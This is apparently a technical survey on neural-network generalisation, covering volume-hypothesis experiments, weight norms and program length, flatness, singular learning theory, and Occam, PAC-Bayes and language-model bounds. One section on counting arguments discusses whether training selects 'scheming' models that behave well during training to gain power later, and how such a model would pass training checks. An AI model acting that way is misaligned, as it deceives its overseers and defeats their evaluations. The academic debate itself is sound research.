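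Guess-and-check approaches perfect generalisation as depth increases. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a random product that fits the measurements of a rank-one matrix probably fits the rest of that matrix too. The chance of failure falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth.

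Neither theorem applies directly to ordinary networks. The depth result assumes a true matrix of rank one and no non-linear units, and it rescales the random weights to keep the product at a fixed size. Deep products do well because the true matrix has the form they tend to take. The width result also covers tanh units, but its proof treats each column of the matrix as the network's output for a separate, unrelated input. Real inputs resemble one another, and a wide network can give similar outputs for similar inputs. Mingard and colleagues note that infinitely wide networks still reach low test error on images.

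### Measuring the volume of good and bad solutions

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the experiments disagree because they used different amounts of data. To test an intermediate range, they trained small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1 on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The base network has 75,958 weights, a deeper one has a few hundred more, and a wider one has about twice as many as the base.

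With ten possible labels per image, guess-and-check would take far too long. The researchers instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for counting states that differ enormously in how common they are. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of g for every pair and repeats these steps:

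1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine, and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Changes that lead to rarer accuracies are therefore more likely to succeed.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, initially about 2.718, which makes the search less likely to stay there or return.
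4. Once the search has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue until f is almost exactly 1.

If one pair of accuracies has a thousand times as many weight settings as another, the search must favour each setting in the smaller group a thousand times as much to visit both pairs equally often. The final estimates therefore show the relative numbers of settings. To speed up the work, several searches covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

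The number of weight settings with perfect training accuracy falls very steeply as test accuracy moves away from its most common value, so guess-and-check would almost always end close to that value. The "random" columns give this value. GD is gradient descent on all the training images at once, and SGD uses small batches. All figures are test accuracies in per cent, and chance is 10 per cent.

| Training images | Network | MNIST: random | MNIST: GD | MNIST: SGD | Fashion: random | Fashion: GD | Fashion: SGD |
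|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
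| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient descent did better in every case, but its advantage generally shrank as the data grew. Across the six combinations of network and image set, GD led by an average of 27 percentage points with 30 images, 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. Counting GD and SGD separately gives twelve gaps, four of which widened between 300 and 600 images, though by no more than the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

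The trend is less clear if we compare error rates. With 30 training images from MNIST, the base network found by random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by GD. With 600 images, it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap in accuracy on MNIST therefore shrinks partly because both methods make fewer errors. The experiment also used at most 600 training images, while the full MNIST training set has 60,000, and its networks lacked the continuous weights of networks in ordinary use.

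The architecture clearly contributes a great deal, since a random network that fits 600 digits gets about three quarters of new ones right. The figures don't show that the optimiser becomes unimportant with more data. (Some researchers use "volume hypothesis" for a different claim, about the size of the low-loss region around a single solution. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, test that version.)

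### The circularity objection

Pakman and colleagues also object to the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises well depends on the correct answers for unseen inputs, as well as on the network and the training data. Suppose a task has two labels, and we swap the correct labels of all the unseen inputs but keep the training data. The same weights still fit the training data and have the same volumes, but a network that was right on 98 per cent of unseen inputs is now right on 2 per cent. The network and its training data alone therefore cannot determine whether good solutions fill most of the volume. Defining good solutions as those that match what the network tends to learn would make the claim that they fill most of the volume true by definition.

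We can avoid circular reasoning by claiming separately that functions with short descriptions have large volumes in weight space and that the functions we want to learn have short descriptions. Pakman and colleagues accordingly treat large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

This works only if we define simplicity independently of the network. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity by giving short codes to whatever it makes probable. Lempel–Ziv complexity meets this condition because we can calculate it from a list of outputs without knowing which network produced them. The definition therefore did not guarantee the connection between complexity and volume found in the experiments on seven-bit functions. The experiments also support the view that the second part of the claim is needed, since the same networks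 generalised badly when the target was complex.

### Counting arguments

The difference between counting functions and measuring their volume also matters for counting arguments. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a general form of these arguments, in which we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies this form of the argument to a network trained on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong. By the counting argument, the network should have overfitted, but it generalised.

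Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for errors outside the training set. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right on less than 53 per cent of test inputs (chance was 50 per cent), while networks trained in the ordinary way were right on 98.5 per cent.

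The counting argument fails because it treats every function as equally likely, while random networks produce some functions more often than others. Counting weight settings instead doesn't solve the problem by itself, because weights are continuous, so there are infinitely many good settings and infinitely many bad ones. Comparing them requires a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of settings. The distribution of starting weights provides one, but it predicts the result of training only if training lands in each region roughly in proportion to the region's size.

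A dispute about deceptive AI systems depends on the same point. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could lead a model to do this, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Carlsmith therefore gives scheming substantial weight, absent some further account of why training would not select schemers, and says that much of the overall case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this argument. Belrose and Pope reply that the argument has the same form as the failed argument for overfitting. They also doubt that a model has a separate goal that could take any of many values, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

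Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that a count weighted by simplicity can still favour schemers and doesn't predict overfitting. They also said that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so right answers there are not evidence against scheming. In a related discussion, Belrose asked, "With respect to which measure though?", and argued that random networks tend to compute functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. That would count against a model that abruptly changes its behaviour when it sees an opportunity. The addition example shows that counting all functions equally is the wrong measure for neural networks, but not how much weight training gives to different goals, which neither side has measured.

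## Weight norm, flatness and program length

Ordinary training never measures program length, but it does control or favour other quantities, such as the size of a network's weights and the flatness of the loss around them. Several results from 2025 and 2026 relate these quantities to program length or circuit size. However, the results describe the best possible network or an average over all networks, so they may not apply to the network that training finds.

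### Small weights and short programs

Most large networks are trained with weight decay, the small penalty on large weights that favoured the trigonometric method in modular addition. The penalty is usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The square root of that sum is a norm, a single number that measures the overall size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in one kind of network, the smallest norm needed to compute a complex function depends almost entirely on the length of the function's shortest program.

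The networks are looped Transformers. They apply the same layers again and again and gain one position of memory after each pass, which lets them carry out any computation that a program can. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights, in units of δ², of any such network that computes the function f. If K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program for f, then

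N(f) ≈ K(f) / log K(f),

and the ratio between the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds for sums of other powers of the weights.

Each non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the sum. The theorem therefore comes down to how much information a given number of connections can hold. Its proof has two halves:

- **From a network to a program.** Suppose a network has n non-zero weights. We can delete every unit that has no non-zero incoming weight, which leaves about n units at most. We then list the non-zero weights. Each one takes about log n bits to locate and a few more for its value, so the list takes about n log n bits. Together with a fixed program that simulates looped Transformers, it is a program for f. K(f) is therefore at most about n log n, which means that n is at least about K(f) / log K(f).
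- **From a program to a network.** A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 possible connections has a million places for a single non-zero weight, so the weight's position can store nearly 20 bits. Musat stores the whole program in such positions. For a program of K bits, about K / log K non-zero weights have enough possible arrangements. A small circuit steps through the rows and columns to read the program into the network's memory, and another circuit simulates a universal computer that runs it.

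For a million-bit program, K / log K is about 50,000. But the theorem describes a limit, and the proof approaches it slowly. With Musat's grid size, storing a million bits takes about 376,000 non-zero weights, and storing a trillion bits still takes about twice K / log K.

Musat also shows that, in the limit of complex tasks, the network with the lowest penalised loss compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code that uses programs, provided the strength of the weight-decay penalty suits the complexity of the task. For data with a million-bit code, the right penalty is about 20 bits for each unit of N, roughly the number needed to locate one connection.

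The smallest networks in the theorem consist mostly of weights of size δ, so their norm is in effect a count of connections. In ordinary networks, weights are usually many times larger than δ, so the norm no longer counts connections. For example, we can split a ReLU unit into 100 copies and give each copy a tenth of the original incoming and outgoing weights. The network's function and the sum of squared weights stay the same, but the copies have 100 times as many connections as the original unit.

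### Circuit size

Ordinary networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers without looping, so they are more like circuits than programs. A circuit needs separate gates for every step of a computation, so a short program that runs for a trillion steps may need an enormous circuit.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to a norm for residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its result to its input. The functions it studies take and return real numbers, so a circuit can only approximate them. If an error of at most ε takes a circuit of about ε^(−γ) gates and γ is 3, halving the error multiplies the circuit's size by 8. Jacot studies functions with γ above 2 and calls them "harder than Monte Carlo". Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples and need four times as many samples to halve their error.

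For these functions, we can approximate the average of a thousand by picking some at random and combining many crude circuits with a few accurate ones. Jacot proves that the average then needs a circuit at most a constant factor larger than its members need, however many there are. The set of functions that need at most a given circuit size is therefore convex, up to that factor, meaning that any average of its members also belongs to it. Convexity matters because a downhill search on a convex problem can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

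The norm, R, is the sum over all weights of each weight's size times how strongly the output responds to that weight. By a rough calculation, we can remove connections at random until about R²/ε² are left, rescale the rest, and change the output by only about ε. A small circuit can therefore approximate a network with a small R. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R. Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction by building networks out of circuits.

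There is a gap between the two bounds, since a network with the smallest norm is only guaranteed to correspond to a circuit of at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, that circuit could have about a million. The bounds also require the function to be fairly smooth. Jacot has not shown that gradient descent finds the smallest norm, and describes a proof of this kind as a future goal. The norm is approximately convex as a measure on functions, but gradient descent adjusts weights, where convexity generally does not hold.

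### Flat minima

According to an older argument, the weights at a flat minimum of the loss have a short description because they can be specified with low precision. A minimum is flat if the weights can move some distance without raising the loss much. A weight between −1 and 1 takes 2 bits to specify if an error of 0.25 is acceptable, because four evenly spaced values are enough. It takes about 10 bits if the weight has to be right to within 0.001.

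In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp added noise to a network's weights during training and counted fewer bits for the weights that tolerated more noise. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a method for finding flat minima. They also argued that a short description requires a minimum to be equally flat for every weight, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recounts.

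Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the main objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct product is 1. It computes the same function at a = 1, b = 1 as at a = 0.01, b = 100, so the two settings generalise equally well. But raising a by 0.01 changes the output by 1 per cent at the first setting and doubles it at the second. The curvature of the squared loss with respect to a is proportional to b², so it is 10,000 times as large at the second setting. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so we can rescale the layers of a large ReLU network in the same way.

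*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes removing this effect by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, this gives a² × b², which is 1 at both settings. A later measure, relative flatness, is also unaffected by rescaling if it is calculated exactly. But researchers have used an upper bound that takes less compute, and *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) points out that rescaling changes this bound. Some had used the bound to certify that networks resist small adversarial changes to their inputs, and others to test whether flatness causes grokking.

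Flatness can also change during ordinary training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that a network's minimum became flatter when training continued after the network had fitted all its training images of handwritten digits. The function stayed the same, and so did the probability that random weights would produce it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) relates sharpness to the complexity of the learned function, and reports that both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly on artificial tasks. Some correct functions need sharp boundaries between classes, so flatness by itself is an unreliable guide to description length.

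### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses volume in place of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the weight settings whose average loss on the data source is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as we demand a better fit. Rescaling the weights multiplies volumes by a constant factor, so it changes c but leaves λ alone.

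Two losses, defined for weights w₁ and w₂ between −1 and 1, show the difference. The loss w₁² + w₂² is a round bowl with its minimum at the centre. The settings with a loss below 10⁻⁴ form a disc of radius 0.01 and area 0.0003. The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minimum is the whole cross formed by the two axes. This loss is below 10⁻⁴ wherever w₁w₂ is between −0.01 and 0.01, a region with an area of 4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.22. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁶ shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the area around the cross by a factor of only about 7.

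The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. A model with d parameters and a bowl-shaped minimum has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have many parameter settings that compute the same function, which can make λ much smaller than d/2. We can therefore think of 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

These volumes determine how well a Bayesian mixture over all weight settings predicts. Watanabe's free-energy formula gives the mixture's total log loss on n independent examples from one source:

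n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability.

L is the average loss of the best weights on those examples, so the remaining terms are the mixture's regret. After n examples, two settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n are hard to tell apart. The settings within 1/n of the best have a share of the prior proportional to V(1/n), and the usual bound for mixtures gives a regret of about log(1/V(1/n)). With 10,000 examples, 1/n is 10⁻⁴. The settings that close to the best have a share of 0.0003/4 for the bowl and 0.22/4 for the cross, so the regrets are about 13.6 bits and 4.2 bits.

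The formula also describes a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Suppose one region of weight space has an average loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 100. Using natural logarithms and ignoring the smaller terms, the second region has the lower total once 0.01n exceeds 90 log n, at about 104,000 examples. With fewer examples, most of the posterior probability is in the first, simpler region, even though it fits worse.

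### Compression tests and universal machines

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient directly to description length. They construct a two-part code that gives shorter codewords to distributions with more volume in weight space. If the model can represent the true source, the code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n bits, plus a bounded term. A less formal argument gives the precision that a network needs. To keep the loss within ε of its minimum, we need about

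(λ/d) · log(1/ε)

bits per weight. A network with a tenth of the coefficient should need a tenth of the bits.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss rose by 0.5. They estimated the coefficient with the method from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), which samples weights near the trained ones and measures how much the loss rises on average. Over long stretches of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

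The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated. A loss increase of 0.5 is also large for a theory about very small tolerances. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients, which nobody knows for large Transformers.

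*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a theorem that also connects the coefficient to Solomonoff induction. The paper constructs a program that imitates a Bayesian mixture over weights. The program chooses a small cell of weight space at random, predicts with the weights at its centre, and divides the cell further as the sequence gets longer. The probability it gives to any sequence is within a factor of about 5.2 of the mixture's. Solomonoff's sum includes this program, so the total log loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds the free energy by at most a constant, which mainly covers the description of the model. The theorem applies to models with computable probabilities that change smoothly with the weights and stay above a fixed minimum. It limits how much worse Solomonoff induction can do than the Bayesian network, but not how much better.

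The coefficient can depend on more than program length. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) treats the entries of a program's code as parameters, each of which can be misread with some probability. A program that corrects these errors as it runs keeps its loss low over a larger region of parameter space, which can reduce its coefficient. Bayesian learning can therefore favor it over a program that makes identical predictions but doesn't correct errors.

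### A cheap form of Solomonoff induction?

Some researchers suggest that fitting a large network is a tractable approximation of Solomonoff induction. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) develops a version of this argument. There are more ways to pad a short program to a fixed length than to pad a long one. In a network, weights that don't affect the output act as the padding, so a uniform prior over weights may favour simple functions much as the universal prior favours short programs.

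Bushnaq proves a bound for a Bayesian mixture over weights. Choose any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε, and consider all the settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε on every possible input. Let C be the logarithm of the total volume divided by the volume of these settings. On N examples, the mixture's expected total log loss is at most

(the expected total loss of w*) + C + Nε.

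If the matching settings fill 2^(−1,000) of the volume, C is 1,000 bits. With a tolerance of 0.001 bits per example and a million examples, the mixture's total loss is then at most 2,000 bits more than that of w*. The proof uses the same inequality as the proof for any other mixture.

Unlike Watanabe's formula, the bound does not require independent examples from one source, so it still holds if a classifier is trained on animals outdoors and then tested on animals indoors. But the settings have to match w* on every input, while Watanabe's volumes require a good fit only on average over the training distribution. This stricter requirement makes the volume smaller and C larger.

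The comparison with Solomonoff induction is complete only if C is close to program length. Bushnaq conjectures that a network could represent any program that runs within its limits on time and memory with a C of about the program's length, plus a constant for simulating a computer. This is probably false for many kinds of network, just as a uniform prior over the parameters of a family of polynomials is unlikely to resemble a prior over programs. Bushnaq could not prove the conjecture even for Transformers that write out intermediate steps, because it is hard to stop the unused weights from interfering with the computation. The attempted constructions multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, a 1,000-bit program would get a prior weight of 2^(−2,000) instead of 2^(−1,000).

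Musat's results on random weights support the same conclusion. Suppose we draw all the weights of a looped Transformer independently from one distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm tends to zero. If the expected number stays finite, the few non-zero weights almost never form a working circuit, and almost every network produces no output. Musat concludes that common weight priors, such as the bell curve, seem unlikely to reproduce the universal prior, but leaves open whether priors whose expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit might still give a useful prior over programs. The strong simplicity bias in the seven-input experiments doesn't contradict this, because those networks had a fixed size and no loops.

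A prior based on the norm itself also fails, because weights that shrink exponentially with N(f) add up to infinity. N(f) is about K / log K, and the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, much faster than the weights shrink. In the limit, choosing the smallest norm can therefore identify the same simplest function as choosing the shortest program, without giving all the other functions the right weights.

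### Optima, averages and the path of training

The results on norms concern the global optimum over all possible networks, and those on the learning coefficient concern a Bayesian average over all weights. Gradient descent may not reach that optimum or match that average. For example, it fails to learn large parity functions, even though short programs can compute them.

The Bayesian average and the trained network can behave differently even on ordinary tasks, so evidence about one method is weak evidence about the other. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled approximately from the posterior of image and text classifiers and got worse predictions than SGD gave. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used sampling that took much more compute. They found that the Bayesian average did better than SGD on test data from the same source as the training data, but surprisingly badly when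 the data shifted.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested whether training can minimise description length when the loss includes it directly. They proved that Transformers have measures of description length under which the shortest total code for the data comes within a constant of the best two-part code that uses programs, as the limits on the network's time and memory grow. They also constructed a version with usable gradients. It uses few bits for weights that cluster around a small number of shared values, and none for weights that can vary freely without affecting the output, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme.

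Shaw and colleagues tested whether networks could compute the parity of a whole string, including strings longer than those in training. They trained one network from random weights and another from weights compiled from a hand-written program.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
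| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution clearly scores better on the objective. Its description is about 3,200 times shorter, and it is the only solution that works on longer strings, but training from random weights did not find it. Training also missed the short solution in a simpler test, where a small network only had to copy its input. The shared values had collapsed into a single broad cluster, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones.

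## Guarantees that do not depend on how the model was found

If a short model fits enough independent data, it will probably predict well on fresh data from the same source, whatever search produced it. Statistical learning theory makes this precise with a bound on the model's error. The bound doesn't require examining all the shorter models, averaging over them, or assuming anything about gradient descent.

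### The Occam bound

Suppose we have n labelled examples, drawn independently from one source. A model's true error is the chance that it mislabels a new example from that source. If we pick a model before seeing the data and its true error is above ε, the chance that it labels all n examples correctly is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

Learners pick their models from many candidates after seeing the data, so they might pick a bad one that fits by luck. The union bound limits this risk. It is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances.

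1. Before seeing the data, fix a code for models in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If L is the length of a model's codeword, Kraft's inequality says that the fractions 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. The cost of Levin search depends on the same fact.
2. Choose a total failure probability δ, and give each model of L bits a share of δ · 2^(−L).
3. For each model, set ε so that e^(−εn) equals its share.
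4. By the union bound, the chance that any model with a true error above its own ε fits all the data is at most the sum of the shares, and so at most δ.

Solving step 3 for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all n examples has a true error of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The bound holds for all models at once, so the learner may choose among them by any method, including guessing. For a model of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples, with δ = 0.01, the error is at most about 0.7 per cent.

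The same formula is useless for a neural network coded weight by weight. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, and with 100,000 examples the bound on the error is about 22,000 per cent. Even at one bit per weight, it is 693 per cent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent anyway.

A similar bound covers models that make some training errors. The true error then exceeds the training error by at most

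√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

which is about 5.9 percentage points for the 1,000-bit model.

We have to fix the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, we could give a one-bit codeword to whichever model happened to fit.

A learner can also describe a rule by pointing to a few of the training examples, which Goldberg and colleagues call sample compression. Suppose a rule answers "yes" above some cut-off, and the learner puts the cut-off at the largest number labelled "no". The cut-off may have infinitely many digits, but pointing to it among 1,000 examples takes about 10 bits. If the rule fits the other 999, its error is at most about 1.2 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

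### PAC learning and Occam algorithms

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A class of functions is PAC learnable if a single algorithm works for every target function in the class and every source of inputs. For any ε and δ we choose, an algorithm given enough labelled examples must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a model whose true error is at most ε. Efficient PAC learning also requires the running time and number of examples to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the input size and the length of the target's description.

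Finding the shortest model that fits is NP-hard for some classes. In 1987, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth showed that a learner can succeed with a longer one. If the target has a description of ℓ bits, an Occam algorithm takes m examples and returns, in polynomial time, a model that fits them all and has at most

ℓ^c · m^α

bits, for fixed constants c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. Because α is below 1, the model grows more slowly than the data. With a 100-bit target, c = 1 and α = ½, a million examples allow a model of 100,000 bits, and the Occam bound is 6.9 per cent. With 100 million examples, it is 0.69 per cent. A learner that memorises one label bit per example has α = 1, so its bound stays at about 69 per cent however much data it gets.

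*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) gives an example in which a longer form of model makes the search easier. Suppose the target answers "yes" if at least one of three lists of conditions holds in full. Finding three such lists that fit the data is NP-hard. But we can multiply out any such rule into a long series of checks, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, and a learner can find a fitting series quickly. With 10 yes-or-no inputs, the three lists take about 48 bits and the series takes up to 8,000, so the learner saves computation but needs more examples for the same guarantee.

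In 1990, Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse. For many classes, if an efficient PAC learner exists, an Occam algorithm does too.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound gives each model a weight of 2^(−L). PAC-Bayes bounds allow any prior P over models, as long as we fix it before seeing the data, and they cover learners that draw their final model at random from a distribution Q. They penalize Q by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P, which is the average of ln(Q/P) over models drawn from Q. This penalty replaces L ln 2 in the bound for models with training errors, apart from a small logarithmic term. If Q always picks the same model, and that model has prior weight 2^(−L), the penalty is L ln 2 again.

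A large volume of good weight settings can therefore replace a short code in the bound. Suppose the settings that fit the data make up 2^(−1,000) of the prior, and the learner finds one of them by guess-and-check. The bound's complexity term is then 1,000 bits, even if writing down any one setting would take millions. The bound doesn't cover a network that gradient descent picked from the same region, unless that network also has a short code or we add suitable noise to its weights.

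In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to calculate non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Wenda Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by compressing the trained weights.

### Bounds for language models

The words of a text are not independent, so the simplest bounds treat each document as one example. But modern language models have hundreds of times as many weights as training documents. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in a December 2023 paper. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), these bounds required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely reduced their performance.

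In 2024, Lotfi's group switched to counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. Finzi and colleagues tightened this kind of bound. If C is the model's description length in bits, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens, the guaranteed gap in log loss is roughly

C ln V + √(2C) + a smaller term for how much the loss varies,

where V is the number of possible tokens. The first two terms arise because log loss has no upper limit. Mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing caps the loss, at a small cost.

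Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight. The gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) and the training loss is about 2, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. A training loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the right token, and the guaranteed loss of 3.8 corresponds to about 2 per cent.

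Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter code, which describes how to train the model instead of listing its weights. It uses two networks, a student that we want to describe and a teacher that trains on real data:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches, using pseudorandom numbers from an agreed seed.
2. The teacher selects one, by a rule that makes the selected batches follow the teacher's own probabilities.
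3. The code records the number of that batch, the student trains on it, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed and the recorded numbers can repeat the training and get exactly the same student, without the teacher or the real data. Each number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions for the batch, so the code is short if the student's predictions stay close to the teacher's. Prequential coding, an older method, records the real training data, so it also needs bits for every unpredictable detail in the data.

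For models with about 20 training tokens per weight, the new code takes close to 1 bit per weight. By the formula above, this reduces the gap to about 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 for a 4-bit code that loses no accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also find that larger models need fewer bits per weight, and fewer bits in total to reach a given loss. When they trained on the same 100 million tokens several times, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the description grew faster than the training loss fell.

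The guarantee applies to the student, not to an ordinary network such as the teacher. Writing out the code could take exponentially long, so the researchers calculate its length without producing it, which is enough for the bound. A more important limitation is that these token-level bounds concern how well the model would predict, on average over the contexts in the training text, if each next token were drawn afresh. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that how this extends to whole new sequences is not fully understood.

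Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of models after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the description of the final model, so they could search with a large model and then compress the result. They trained a teacher with many adjustable numbers, starting from the open model Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a student to imitate it, adjusting only a very small set of numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the small set gave bounds 15 per cent lower on average.

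They tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts for each. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. For mathematics, the size of the penalty implies a description of roughly a kilobyte.

That kilobyte describes only the changes to the base model, so the proof needs the base model to be independent of the prompts. Some of the data were public before Qwen3.5 came out in 2026. If its earlier training included them, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

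### Held-out test data

The simplest guarantee of this kind comes from testing a finished model on examples that played no part in choosing it. Only one model is then in question, so the bound needs no term for description length. With 10,000 test examples and 99 per cent confidence, the true error exceeds the test error by at most

√(ln(100) / 20,000),

or about 1.5 percentage points. The margin is the same for a 10-bit program and a network with a trillion weights. A held-out test therefore gives a much tighter bound than compression for most large models, though it doesn't explain why they generalise.

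Choosing the best of several models by their test scores weakens the guarantee. If we fix 1,000 models in advance, the union bound widens the margin only from 1.5 points to 2.4. The margin grows much faster if developers use each result to design the next model. Even if they learn only whether each new model beat the previous one, 1,000 rounds allow up to 2^1,000 possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final model. Each answer widens the margin as much as one bit of description does, and the margin grows to about 19 points.

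Ebtekar and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a learner keeps drawing random functions that fit the training data until one passes the test. In their arithmetic example with 19 possible answers, passing a test of five new inputs would take about 2.5 million draws on average. The successful function would still be right only one time in 19 on the remaining inputs.

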